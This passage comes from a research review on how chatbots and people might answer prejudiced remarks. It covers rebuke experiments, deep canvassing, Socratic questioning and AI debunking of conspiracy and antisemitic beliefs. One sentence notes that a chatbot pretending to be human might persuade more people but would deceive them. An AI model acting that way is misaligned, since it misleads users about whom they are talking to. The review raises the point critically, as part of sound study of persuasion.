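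The direct chatbot told users what they should and should not do. The polite one suggested an alternative and left the choice to them. The third began to criticize the plan, hesitated and then corrected itself, as if the criticism had slipped out. Participants rated their reactions from 1 to 7 and described in their own words how the reply had affected their plans.

| Reaction | Direct | Polite | Slip and correction |
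| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Threat to freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Surprise | 2.26 | 1.87 | 2.52 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
| Said their plan was unaffected | 52% | 27% | 40% |
| Said they would change their plan | 11% | 33% | 22% |

The polite chatbot produced the least anger and the most willingness to change. The difference in anger between the direct and polite chatbots was fairly large (d = 0.70), although average anger was near the bottom of the scale even with the direct chatbot. One participant wanted to watch television "just to spite the algorithm, even though I knew it was correct". This participant showed reactance while accepting the facts, so a reply can convince someone and still make their behaviour worse.

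Some participants found the polite chatbot bland, and one expected to forget what it had said. Many found the chatbot that slipped and corrected itself funnier and more human, though others found it rude. It also caused more guilt than the polite one, and one participant wrote, "Even though it is a robot I don't want to disappoint it". However, the style that caused the most guilt in this experiment did not persuade the most people.

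Some of the polite chatbot's advantage could come from offering a reason rather than from politeness. In Cox and colleagues' examples, it often mentions a benefit, such as a smaller carbon footprint, while the direct chatbot only gives orders.

The scenarios also made persuasion easier than it would be with prejudice. Participants imagined they had already decided to eat better or travel sustainably, and the chatbot reminded them of that decision, but few people who complain about immigrants have decided to stop. The direct chatbot was less persuasive on social matters such as travel, water use and voting than on personal ones, and one participant objected that it "had no place in pushing me to vote or not". A user who sees immigration as a political question might feel the same about a rebuke.

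### People confronted about a biased remark

Psychologists have studied rebukes between people for longer, and have usually measured what people do next as well as how they feel. Czopp, Monteith and Mark published three experiments in 2006 that many later researchers copied. Participants looked at photographs with short descriptions and said what they inferred about each person. Some descriptions were ambiguous. A black man who "can be found behind bars", for instance, might be a criminal or a bartender.

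The researchers, posing as fellow participants, then objected in a typed conversation that some of the answers were stereotypical. Participants later did the task again with new descriptions. The typed exchange looks a little like a chat with an AI, except that participants believed a person was criticizing them.

Participants felt angry with the person who had confronted them and rated that person badly, especially if the criticism was hostile. But they also felt bad about themselves, and afterwards they gave fewer stereotypical answers than people nobody had confronted. This reduction did not depend on how hostile the criticism was or on whether a black or a white person had made it. In the third experiment, participants also reported less prejudiced attitudes.

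Western Washington University's *Lessons in the Delicate Art of Confronting Offensive Speech* gives "That's racist!" as an example of a harsh confrontation, and asking whether everyone should be treated the same as an example of a mild one. In it, Czopp says that tone affects how angry and defensive people are at first, but that their attitudes are usually less race-based on later tests. Monteith has written that the social costs to the person who speaks up "do not interfere in the least with bias reduction".

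People can therefore dislike a rebuke and still be influenced by it. The chatbot experiments cannot separate these reactions, because they mostly measured how people said they felt about a reply or what they said they intended to do. An irritated participant may deny that the reply had any influence. If Czopp and colleagues had only asked participants what they thought of their critic, the harsh rebukes would have seemed ineffective.

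The results could also differ because most people accept that others may object to racism, while many regard what they eat as their own business. A person criticized by a fellow student may also worry about that student's opinion in a way they wouldn't about a chatbot's.

### What later confrontation experiments found

Wood and colleagues combined 91 published and unpublished results from 36 groups of participants. On average, confrontation had a medium effect (d = 0.54), meaning the typical person who was confronted showed less bias than about 70 percent of those who were not. But the results varied a great deal, and the researchers would expect a new study to find anything from a small increase in bias to a very large reduction. The more precise studies tended to find smaller effects, so 0.54 may be too high.

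The effect of confrontation varied by outcome. It was medium to large on whether people used or endorsed stereotypes, and small to medium on behaviour and on people's intentions to watch for their own biases. Confrontation had no significant effect on prejudiced beliefs, which researchers measured with questionnaires on topics such as sexism. Only two results concerned warmth towards a group, too few for a separate estimate.

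So a rebuke seems better at changing what people say than what they believe. Perhaps participants only learned which answers their critic objected to, since researchers often confronted them about a task and then gave them more of the same task. That would still help other people. Wood and colleagues quote Czopp's argument that even "situational compliance" spares the targets of prejudice some harm and strengthens the norm against it. But these experiments give little reason to think a chatbot's rebuke would change a user's mind about Jews and banks.

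Some effects last beyond the conversation. Rutgers' *Speaking Up Against Bigotry Can Reduce Bad Behavior* reports an experiment by Chaney and Sanchez in which students still stereotyped less in an online follow-up test. The effect can last about a week in studies of this kind, but few researchers have tested for it later than that. The evidence on behaviour comes from only two studies, one of which used public rebukes on Twitter.

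Confronting people about a stereotype of one group may also reduce their stereotyping of other groups. UCLA Anderson Review describes three studies in which researchers confronted white people over a stereotype of black people, and those people also stereotyped Latino people and women less. This fits better with the idea that they had become more careful about stereotypes in general than with their having learned a rule about one word or one group.

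Rebukes that made an argument were not clearly more or less effective than ones that only pointed out the bias or its harm. Rebukes from a computer also worked, which is encouraging for chatbots, though the computer typically gave automated feedback on a task rather than holding a conversation. Wood and colleagues also cite research in which people often became defensive when a computer told them they were biased.

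This research is hard to apply to a user who openly states a prejudice, for two reasons. First, many of the rebukes included some explanation, so they were not pure condemnation. In one experiment, the critic suggested that a black man wandering the streets could be a lost tourist, which is close to debunking. Second, the participants were mostly young white Americans, often students, and many had only chosen a stereotypical answer in an ambiguous task. People caught out in that way might plausibly feel guilty, but someone who has just defended a conspiracy theory in three paragraphs may argue with the rebuke instead.

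### Robots that answer sexist remarks

Winkle, Melsión and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Robot Credibility and Challenging Gender Norms in Responding to Abusive Behaviour*, compared three ways a robot could respond to abuse, which were refusing, arguing and insulting the abuser. They showed 311 Swedish pupils aged 10 to 15 a video of a female-looking robot called Sara, which encouraged girls to study robotics. A male actor then insulted the robot, and in the version for older pupils he added that girls should be in the kitchen. The researchers measured the pupils' gender bias before and after the video.

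Sara gave one of three answers. One was a refusal, "I won't respond to that", which was Siri's reply to insults at the time. Another was an argument that teams with both men and women make better robots. In the third, Sara called the actor an idiot, or stupid for younger pupils, and said she wouldn't want to work with him.

Pupils rated their agreement, from 0 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree), with the statement that girls find computer science and robots harder to understand than boys do. Among the 41 boys who heard the argument, average agreement fell from 1.66 to 1.41. Agreement did not change significantly among boys who heard the refusal or the insult. Girls rated the arguing robot as the most credible and the refusing robot as the least.

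The drop is small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and comes from comparing the same boys before and after the video, one of many comparisons in the study. A significant change in one group but not in another does not show that the argument worked better than the refusal, and the researchers report no direct test of that difference. The argument also didn't address whether girls find the subject harder.

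In *Norm-Breaking Responses to Sexist Abuse*, Winkle, Jackson and colleagues repeated the experiment using the video with 225 adults from universities in the United States, Sweden and Japan. The effect did not appear again, and none of the robot's answers changed participants' views about girls and computer science by more than a trivial amount. Participants again found the robot more credible when it argued than when it refused. The researchers suggest that adults may be harder to influence than schoolchildren, but the first result may also have been due to chance.

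The researchers also asked the adults how the robot should respond to such a student. In all three countries, most support went to showing understanding without apologizing. Arguing back was not among the options, so the study did not test whether people would have preferred it. An earlier study by Chin and Yi found that empathetic replies caused the most guilt in people who abused a chatbot. Most of those replies were apologies, however, and Winkle and colleagues worry that a female-sounding machine that apologizes for being abused would reinforce the idea that women should put up with abuse. Chin and Yi had also told their participants to be abusive, so any guilt they felt was about abuse they were acting out on instruction.

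### Whether refusal entrenches or contains prejudice

No published experiment appears to have measured people's prejudice after a chatbot refused to discuss a prejudiced belief they held. Each of the main studies lacks at least one part of this design.

| Study | Did anyone refuse to engage? | What participants did | Did researchers measure bias afterwards? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zheng and colleagues | Yes | Played users with requests | No |
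| Cox and colleagues | No | Played users with unwise plans | No |
| Cercas Curry and Rieser | Yes | Rated replies to other people's abuse | No |
| Czopp, Monteith and Mark | No | Gave stereotypical answers themselves | Yes |
| Winkle and colleagues (robot videos) | Yes | Watched someone else insult a robot | Yes |

The robot videos come closest, but they tested the effect on onlookers rather than on the person who made the remark. There is slightly more evidence on condemnation, because one experiment on debunking by AI included a condition in which the AI only labelled a belief dangerous.

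The claim that refusal entrenches prejudice is a guess. It usually rests on reactance, the tendency to resist pressure, and flat refusals do annoy people. But annoyance alone doesn't show that a belief has grown stronger. The people whom Czopp and colleagues confronted were also annoyed, and they stereotyped less afterwards.

The claim that refusal keeps prejudice from spreading is no better supported. Researchers don't know whether users who are refused drop the subject, post about it or ask a more agreeable chatbot, and would have to follow them after the conversation to find out.

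Which claim is closer to the truth might depend on how the refusal is worded. "I can't help with that" gives the user no reason, so it may have much the same effect as silence. "I can't discuss claims like that about Jewish people" implies disapproval, so it could act as a mild rebuke, with the same benefits and risks. Most of the refusals that Li and colleagues collected from recent models cited ethical reasons, so an experiment today would need to test both versions.

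An experiment on refusal would also have to follow up the users who quit. If they were the angriest ones, refusal would seem to have reduced prejudice even if it had changed nobody's views.

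## Experiments in which people talk others out of prejudice

Researchers have tested engagement more directly than refusal. Political scientists have randomly assigned thousands of people to talk about either a disliked group or something else, then surveyed them over the following weeks or months. Most of these experiments used deep canvassing, and in all of them a human did the persuading.

This research began with a fraudulent study, published in *Science* in 2014, which reported that a short doorstep conversation had a lasting effect on opinions about gay marriage. According to Retraction Watch's *Science advances incrementally* (2016), David Broockman and Joshua Kalla found problems with the study when they tried to repeat it. Its first author admitted to falsifying some details, including how the data were collected, and the journal retracted it. Broockman and Kalla then ran their own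 experiment with the Los Angeles LGBT Center, whose canvassing the retracted study had described.

### A deep-canvassing conversation, step by step

The fullest description of the method comes from Kalla and Broockman (2019), in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*. In 2018, canvassers in Tennessee and California used this script to talk about unauthorized immigrants, people who live in the country without legal permission:

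1. The canvasser knocks unannounced, asks for the voter's opinion on an immigration policy, and asks what the voter sees as the considerations on each side.
2. The canvasser tells a story about an immigrant they know, or about themselves if they are one, and asks about the voter's own experience with immigrants.
3. The canvasser asks about a time when the voter badly needed compassion and somebody showed it. The training put the most weight on this step.
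4. The canvasser asks questions that invite the voter to connect these stories with the lives of immigrants.
5. The canvasser corrects common misconceptions and explains why they support the policy.
6. The canvasser asks whether the conversation changed the voter's mind, and why.

Suppose a voter says that immigrants take local people's jobs. The canvasser asks about compassion instead of objecting, and the voter remembers a neighbour who cooked for the family during an illness. The canvasser then asks whether an immigrant family might ever need a neighbour like that. If the conversation goes well, the voter says something that conflicts with their first answer. Canvassers reported that this happened often.

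Deep canvassing therefore contains some of each kind of engagement: narrative exchange in steps 2 and 3, something close to Socratic questioning in step 4, and debunking in step 5. A good result for the whole conversation doesn't show which part produced it.

Kalla and Broockman expected the stories to matter because people find a story harder to argue with than a statistic. If a canvasser says that immigrants are a small share of the population, a voter can reply that they still compete for jobs, but there is no such obvious reply to one person's story. They also expected a non-judgmental listener to make voters less defensive, since people dislike admitting they were wrong.

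For the same reason, they suspect that condemnation makes people defend their prejudices, although they accept that it may discourage hostile behaviour. Their experiments can't confirm this, because no group of voters was assigned to a canvasser who condemned them.

### Ten minutes on transgender rights

Broockman and Kalla (2016) studied conversations in Miami soon after the county passed a law protecting transgender people from discrimination. They recruited 1,825 voters for what looked like a general opinion survey. Canvassers then tried to talk with half of them about transgender people and the other half about recycling, and 501 people came to the door.

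The conversations about transgender people lasted around ten minutes. Canvassers explained the word "transgender", showed a video with arguments on both sides, and asked voters about a time when others had judged them for being different. They then encouraged voters to use that experience to understand transgender people's lives.

In later surveys, voters who had these conversations rated transgender people about 10 points more warmly than those who had talked about recycling. This was a large change for a ten-minute conversation, given that Americans' average rating of gay men and lesbians rose by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. The difference was still there three months later and appeared among both Democrats and Republicans. Canvassers were effective whether or not they were transgender.

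Three days and three weeks after the conversations, the two groups supported the law equally. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many people in the recycling group did not know what "transgender" meant, so they defined it in the question from the six-week survey onwards. Voters who had discussed transgender people were then 0.36 points more supportive on a scale from −3 to +3. The gap remained after the researchers showed everyone an attack advertisement, and at three months it was 0.30.

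One conversation can change both how people feel about a group and what they think of a policy, but these are separate outcomes. Someone who feels warmer towards a group may not connect that feeling to a law until they know the law protects that group.

### Stories compared with arguments

The Miami experiment could not show whether the stories mattered, because voters also heard facts and a definition. Kalla and Broockman addressed this in three larger experiments, in which 230 canvassers reached 6,869 voters in seven places.

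In the experiment on immigration, canvassers reached 2,374 people. One group had the full conversation. A second had the same conversation without the stories, though canvassers still asked for their opinions, corrected misconceptions and made arguments. A third talked briefly about an unrelated subject.

The other two experiments concerned transgender people. In one, canvassers showed every voter in the treatment groups a video of a transgender woman. She described how a restaurant manager had tried to make her use the men's toilet and how other customers had stepped in. The canvassers also exchanged personal stories with half of these voters. In the other experiment, canvassers exchanged stories by phone and showed no video.

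The effect sizes below combine answers to questions about prejudice and questions about policy. The first column covers everyone who answered the door or phone, including people who ended the conversation at once. The second is an estimate for those who stayed long enough to give their opinion.

| Conversation | Effect on everyone reached (d) | Effect on those who took part (d) |
| --- | --- | --- |
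| Miami, transgender people: stories and a video | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Immigrants: stories and arguments | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Immigrants: arguments only | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Transgender people: personal stories and a video story | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Transgender people: video story only | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Transgender people: personal stories by phone | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Arguments alone had no detectable effect, and the difference between the two conversations about immigrants was larger than chance would explain. This is evidence against one kind of debunking, in which a stranger answers a list of common misconceptions. But the canvassers worked from a script, so the experiment did not test fuller debunking, which answers the particular reasons a person gives.

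The full conversation also lasted longer, 11 minutes rather than 5. Kalla and Broockman doubt that the extra time explains the difference, because in the experiment with the video, 10.5-minute conversations did no better than 7.7-minute ones.

All these effects are small. If d is 0.08, the average person who was offered the full conversation has a more favourable attitude than about 53 percent of the comparison group, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect. On one question about legal status for people brought to the country illegally as children, strong support rose by 4.7 percentage points, or about one more strong supporter for every 21 people who answered the door.

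The effects lasted, though the evidence for this is stronger for policy opinions than for prejudice. Three to six months after the conversations about immigrants, the effect on policy opinions was still clear (d = 0.08). The effect on prejudice alone had fallen from 0.07 to 0.05, which is small enough that it could be due to chance. In the experiments about transgender people, prejudice was still lower at the last survey, about a month after the conversations.

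Canvassers chose areas where they expected more hostility to immigrants, and the conversations also worked on Republicans during an election campaign in which President Trump repeatedly warned about immigration. But the voters were members of the public, not committed extremists such as people who have spent years reading conspiracy theories about Jewish bankers.

### Which part of the conversation works

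The video experiment gave the first evidence that voters may not need to recall times when they were judged or helped. When canvassers showed only the video, 12 percent of voters told a story of their own, compared with 69 percent when canvassers asked for one, but the effects were about the same. The comparison was too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit from recalling such experiences.

Kalla and Broockman (2023), in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, separately tested three techniques that earlier canvassers had combined. In analogic perspective-taking, voters recall an experience of their own that resembles what a group that faces prejudice goes through. In vicarious perspective-giving, they describe the experience of a group member they know. In perspective-getting, they hear a story about a member of the group. The field and survey experiments supported perspective-getting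 as a way to reduce prejudice.

The woman in the video was a stranger to both canvassers and voters, but her story still worked. A chatbot could therefore pass on a real person's account without needing a life story of its own, which makes the method easier to adapt for chatbots than the doorstep script suggests. Researchers have begun to test with AI canvassers whether an account has the same effect when read as text on a screen.

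Stories may also have different effects from facts. In *When Hearts Meet Minds*, Adida, Lo and colleagues ran three studies on refugees with nearly 15,000 Americans over three years and found that information and perspective-getting affect different outcomes. A chatbot may therefore need to use both facts and stories to correct a user's false claim about refugees and make the user less hostile to them.

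### Whether attentive listening helps

People who train canvassers usually stress listening, which has a respectable theory behind it. Itzchakov, Weinstein and colleagues (2020), in *Can high quality listening predict lower speakers' prejudiced attitudes?*, reasoned that a good listener helps speakers gain insight into themselves and explore thoughts they would otherwise find threatening. A speaker might then notice, without being told, that a prejudice conflicts with their other values.

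Santoro, Broockman and colleagues (2025), in *Listen for a change?*, tested whether listening makes persuasion work better. Trained canvassers held video conversations of about ten minutes with 1,485 people in the United States about unauthorized immigration. The researchers randomly and independently assigned whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and whether the canvasser listened attentively and without judgment, so a conversation could include both, either one alone, or neither.

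The story reduced prejudice and changed opinions on policy, and the change lasted at least five weeks. Attentive listening improved participants' opinion of the canvasser and led them to think more about what they heard, but the story was just as persuasive without it.

This result undercuts half of the original theory of Kalla and Broockman, who both helped run the test. As with rebukes, how much people liked the other person poorly predicted whether their prejudice changed.

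Santoro and colleagues tested less attentive listening but did not test calling people bigots, so their experiment does not show that tone is unimportant. Voters at the door and chatbot users can also leave at any moment, and being heard might persuade some of them to stay long enough for the story. That is plausible, but the experiment could not show it because participants had already agreed to a conversation.

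### Asking people how something works

Socratic questioning relies on the user's own doubts, so it needs a way to produce them. The best-known proposal comes from research on a kind of overconfidence that psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Most people think they understand how a toilet or a combination lock works until somebody asks them to explain it step by step.

Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013), in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, applied the idea to politics. They asked 198 Americans to rate how well they understood six policies, including a flat tax, sanctions on Iran and a higher retirement age. Participants then explained in detail how two of the policies would work and rated their understanding again. The average rating fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a scale from 1 to 7.

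Their opinions also became slightly more moderate. Fernbach and colleagues measured extremity as the distance between a person's opinion, from 1 (strongly against) to 7 (strongly in favour), and the midpoint of 4:

extremity = |opinion − 4|

An answer of 1 or 7 has an extremity score of 3, and an answer of 4 has a score of 0. Among the 87 people who gave their opinions both before and after explaining, average extremity fell from 1.41 to 1.28.

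A second experiment, with 112 people, compared explaining how a policy works with listing reasons for supporting or opposing it. Only explaining made people's opinions more moderate, probably because people can give a value or a feeling as a reason, while trying to explain a policy exposes gaps in their understanding. In a third experiment, people who had explained a policy gave less money to campaign groups.

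If this held for prejudice, a chatbot could make good use of it. Asking "Why do you think Jews control the banks?" would invite a list of reasons, while asking the user to explain step by step how a small group could secretly direct thousands of banks might expose a gap in their understanding.

But later studies did not replicate the effect on opinions. Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, repeated the second experiment with 306 people and again with 405, and the third with 343. Participants again admitted that they understood less than they had thought but kept their opinions. Walker, Zhang and Cheng (2024), in *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism*, studied 5,139 people in Hong Kong after the protests there and found more extreme positions among those who had explained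 a policy. FORRT's *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, an entry in a register of replications, lists both papers as failed replications.

People can learn that they don't understand something and remain just as sure about what should happen. The title of an MIT thesis, *Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion* (Humiston, 2023), suggests that exposing this lack of understanding might even make a later argument less persuasive. A chatbot that questions a user before offering facts can't assume that the questions have made the user more receptive.

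Crawford and Ruscio confirmed the older finding that people who justify a belief come to hold it more strongly. A chatbot might naturally ask "Why do you think that?" to find out which reasons to debunk, but the question could strengthen the user's belief. It might be safer to ask where the user heard the claim, or what happened at work, though none of these studies compared such questions.

### The same exercise tested on prejudice

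*I know that I know nothing* (Voelkel, Brandt and Colombo, 2018) dealt with a subject closer to hostility to a group than taxes and pensions are. It is well established that people dislike groups whose political and social beliefs differ from their own, and the paper tested whether making people humbler would weaken this tendency.

In the main study, 492 Americans rated how far the beliefs of 30 social groups differed from their own. They then chose three policies that mattered to them and either explained how the policies would work or listed reasons for their position. Finally, they rated each group's warmth and morality, and how willing they were to spend time with its members.

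Explaining the policies made people less confident that they understood them, but disagreement predicted prejudice just as strongly afterwards. Among people with strong political views, the strength of this link was 0.40 after explaining and 0.41 after listing reasons. An earlier study of 296 people had found signs that the exercise might help political moderates, but this result did not replicate.

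Of the participants asked to explain, 41 percent did not finish the study, compared with 25 percent of those asked for reasons. Participants were offered a dollar to take part, so an unpaid chatbot user who finds such questions tiresome has even less reason to continue.

Voelkel and colleagues ran the experiment closest to Socratic questioning about prejudice, but they did not ask anyone to explain a belief about a group, such as the belief that immigrants cause crime or that Jews run finance. A false belief about a group might be easier to unsettle than a policy opinion, which depends partly on values, but this is a guess.

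### What motivational interviewing can lend

Motivational interviewing is a counselling method that draws out a person's own reasons for change. A counsellor might ask a heavy drinker what they like about drinking, what worries them about it, and how important cutting down is to them. The counsellor rephrases the worries and asks for more detail, so that the drinker makes the case for cutting down themselves.

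The method was developed to treat drinking problems, and most research on it concerns health habits. To reduce defensiveness in diversity training, Legate and Weinstein (2024) propose combining it with self-determination theory, which holds that people change more readily when they feel the choice is theirs. They describe motivation as necessary but not sufficient, and recommend combining the training with changes in how organisations work. They base their proposal on related research and did not run a trial in which counsellors interviewed prejudiced people.

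Some experimental support comes from *Ironic effects of anti prejudice messages*, which compared appeals to people's own reasons for avoiding prejudice with pressure to comply. As predicted, pressure increased prejudice in both experiments. The first used brochures and the second subtle cues, so neither involved a conversation. The result is also hard to reconcile with research on confrontation, in which people who were told off usually showed less bias afterwards. Perhaps a rebuke about something a person has just said feels different from a general demand not to be prejudiced.

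Motivational interviewing needs some wish to change. Many drinkers have tried to cut down and have mixed feelings about it. Someone who believes that immigrants are ruining the country may have no doubts, and if a counsellor asks what worries them about that belief, they may talk only about immigrants. The method looks more promising for a user who is already uneasy, such as one who writes that they hate how angry they have become or that their daughter has stopped visiting.

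The evidence for Socratic questioning is weaker than the evidence for stories. The deep-canvassing and listening experiments measured both prejudice and policy opinions. Most research on explanation measured only policy opinions, and the original result has failed to replicate. The main evidence for motivational interviewing concerns drinking and similar habits.

### How large and lasting the effects usually are

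Many published studies on prejudice report effects much larger than 0.08, but publication bias inflates those results. Journals are more likely to publish striking findings, so studies that found no effect tend to stay unpublished.

Selective publication can greatly exaggerate the effects found in small experiments. Suppose a conversation has a true effect of d = 0.1, and many teams test it with 50 people in each group. With groups this small, the margin of error is about 0.4, so a result has to reach roughly 0.4 to be statistically significant. If journals accept only significant results in the hoped-for direction, the average published effect will be at least four times the true effect.

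In *Prejudice Reduction*, Paluck, Porat and colleagues (2020) combined the results of randomized experiments on reducing prejudice and found worrying signs of this bias. Most of the experiments tested brief interventions whose long-term effects are unclear. Kalla and Broockman likewise note that the few methods known to work usually either have effects that wear off within days or take months or years of intensive effort.

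Deep canvassing is unusual mainly because its effects last. The evidence is also more trustworthy than most, because the three later experiments were large and the researchers registered their main analyses in advance. But the later effects were only about half the size of the Miami effect, or smaller. Kalla and Broockman had expected a drop because the new organisations had less experience with long conversations. A charity or company that copies the method would probably see the smaller effect.

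Rebukes had a larger average effect than stories, but researchers usually measured it soon afterwards. They measured the effect of canvassers' conversations weeks or months later, in a survey that appeared unrelated, so the comparison doesn't show that rebukes work better than stories.

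## Experiments in which AI argues with believers about facts

Canvassers who used arguments without stories had no detectable effect on voters' attitudes, but they were answering a standard list of misconceptions. Because a language model can answer whatever reasons a person gives, researchers have used models to test debunking tailored to each person.

### The first experiments

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had Americans who believed a conspiracy theory argue about it with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model. The procedure, which most later studies copied, went like this:

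1. The participant describes a conspiracy theory they believe and the evidence that convinces them.
2. A model sums this up in one statement, which the participant rates from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers exclude anyone whose rating is below 50.
3. A computer assigns the participant by chance to the treatment or the control group.
4. The participant has a three-round conversation with the model. In the treatment group, the model tries to talk the participant out of the theory by rebutting the evidence they gave. In the control group, they discuss something unrelated, such as whether cats are better than dogs.
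5. The participant rates the same statement again.

In Hendrix (2024), *Using AI to Engage People about Conspiracy Beliefs*, Rand describes a participant who was certain that the American government had staged the attacks of 11 September 2001. One reason they gave was that a third building at the World Trade Center collapsed although no plane hit it. The model replied that debris from one of the towers had hit the building and set it on fire. The participant objected that burning jet fuel isn't hot enough to melt steel. The model agreed, but pointed out that steel loses half its strength at a much lower temperature. The participant's confidence fell from 100 to 40.

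The model tells people they are wrong and explains why, often after saying that it understands their doubts. Rand says it does not use the Socratic method.

The conversations with the AI lasted 8.4 minutes on average and reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 percent, according to MIT Sloan's *Can AI talk us out of conspiracy theories?* (2024). About one in four participants ended up on the disbelieving side of the scale, and the reduction was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker assessed 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

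In June 2026 *Science* attached a warning to the paper. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explains that the researchers had applied their rules for excluding participants inconsistently, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September, with 2,044 believers in the main analyses, and the reduction in belief was still about 20 percent. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own. The errors don't seem to have produced the finding.

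### Why the conversations change beliefs

Participants might have changed their minds because they trusted a machine to be neutral, because it was polite, or because it overwhelmed them with text. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested such explanations by changing one feature of the conversation at a time. Their two studies had 1,290 and 903 participants.

| Version of the conversation | Study | Average fall in belief (points) |
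| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard debunking | 1 | 10.9 |
| Model told to inform, not persuade | 1 | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 1 | 13.8 |
| Researchers presented it as a debate | 1 | 11.9 |
| Researchers warned participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 1 | 9.1 |
| Model told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 1 | 3.8 |
| Standard debunking | 2 | 14.6 |
| One tailored message, no conversation | 2 | 11.8 |
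| Unrelated conversation | 2 | 1.4 |

Removing the facts was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. Participants warned that the AI would try to change their minds moved almost as far as the others, even though such a warning should have provoked reactance. The first study could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points, so the warning may have reduced the effect by a few points. The researchers can be more confident that every version with facts kept at least half of the standard effect.

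The results for the version that informed without trying to persuade suggest that developers can follow OpenAI's 2025 default against persuading users and still change beliefs about as effectively, with little or no loss, provided their models present the counter-evidence.

A single message had about 79 percent of the effect of a whole conversation. Under 1 percent of participants dropped out of the single-message group, compared with 5 percent of the conversation group. A chatbot might therefore do most of its debunking in one reply, before an annoyed user leaves. But participants in this study had already written out the evidence for their beliefs, whereas a chatbot may have to ask for a user's reasons first.

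Research suggests that asking users to justify a belief could make them more certain of it, but *Just the Facts* found no sign of this. Participants who rated their belief after setting out their evidence averaged 80.5, and those who rated it beforehand averaged 82.5. However, both groups had already explained briefly why they found the theory convincing, so the comparison may have missed an effect.

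The version without facts comes closest in this research to condemnation within a conversation, because participants were still told that the theory was false. Belief fell by 3.8 points, though the unrelated conversations in the second study suggest that about one point of that might have happened anyway. With facts ruled out, the model also used many more stories, metaphors and examples than usual, so this was not pure condemnation.

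Facts may not fully explain why these conversations reduce belief. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run within days of the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Almost nothing was known about the first gunman's motives, so the model had few facts to offer. It relied more on urging caution and asking open questions, and still reduced belief by 7 points compared with an unrelated conversation. After the Kirk killing, when more was known, the reduction was 7.5 points.

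Some participants in these experiments read a list of the known facts instead of talking to the model. The conversations reduced belief by about 6 points more than the list did, so the list reduced it by only about a point. As with the canvassers, a standard set of facts had little effect, perhaps because it didn't address people's own reasons for their beliefs.

### Whether it matters that the speaker is an AI

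Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert, though all were talking to GPT-4o. The description made no significant difference to the effect on conspiracy beliefs, although 21 percent of the "expert" group suspected an AI. Nearly half of the people assigned to each description dropped out, slightly more in the "expert" group, but the result held when the researchers assumed that nobody who left had changed their mind.

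A later study, *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite. Participants discussed conspiracy theories about COVID-19 with a chatbot. Compared with a control group, belief fell by 7.9 points among those who knew it was an AI and by 13.8 points among those who thought they were talking to a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. Participants rated the supposed human as more neutral and less of a threat to their freedom, although the researchers had expected the AI to be rated better on both.

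Ballot and colleagues suggest that people may be warier of AI, especially on health, than they were when Boissin's team collected its data. Another possible reason is that Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human. They may have been the more suspicious participants, and similarly suspicious people stayed in the AI group, though the two sets of people looked similar in age, education and initial belief.

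Other evidence suggests that suspicion of the model matters. Costello and colleagues combined three experiments and found that debunking worked better on people who trusted AI more, but it still reduced belief by almost 11 points among those with low trust. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, doubts about a model's neutrality also made people less willing to let AI challenge their opinions again. A user who thinks that Jews control technology companies might distrust a chatbot for that reason.

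The lower of Ballot's two figures applies to a chatbot that is honest about being an AI. Pretending to be human might persuade more people, but it would deceive them.

### The experiment on antisemitic beliefs

Most of these experiments let participants choose any conspiracy theory, and many chose one that had little to do with prejudice. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, used the same method on theories about Jews. It also included a group whose belief was labeled but not debunked, which makes it the most direct comparison of debunking with condemnation.

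In January 2025 the researchers asked 2,432 American adults to rate six antisemitic theories. One held that a secretive group with significant Jewish influence controls governments and media, and another that the evidence for the Holocaust is unreliable or exaggerated. Half of the sample, 1,224 people, rated at least one theory above the midpoint of the scale and went on to the experiment. The researchers recruited from an online panel and balanced the sample by political party, so this does not mean that half of all Americans hold such beliefs.

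These participants explained the theory they believed most and their evidence for it, and rated their confidence in a summary. Each of them also rated how favourably they saw Jews and ten other groups. The computer then assigned them to one of three groups:

- The debunking group discussed the theory with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. The researchers instructed it to make the strongest case it could, without flattery, and to concentrate on facts instead of scolding people.
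- The control group talked to Claude about the pros and cons of working from home.
- The label group had the same conversation about working from home. They then read a notice that an AI had evaluated their belief and found it to be a conspiracy theory, and that conspiracy theories are dangerous.

The participants gave widely varying reasons for their beliefs. Of the claims they made to support the theory that Jewish groups are changing the make-up of the American population to win elections, 60 percent came from just one person each. A canvasser with a script would not have had answers ready for most of them.

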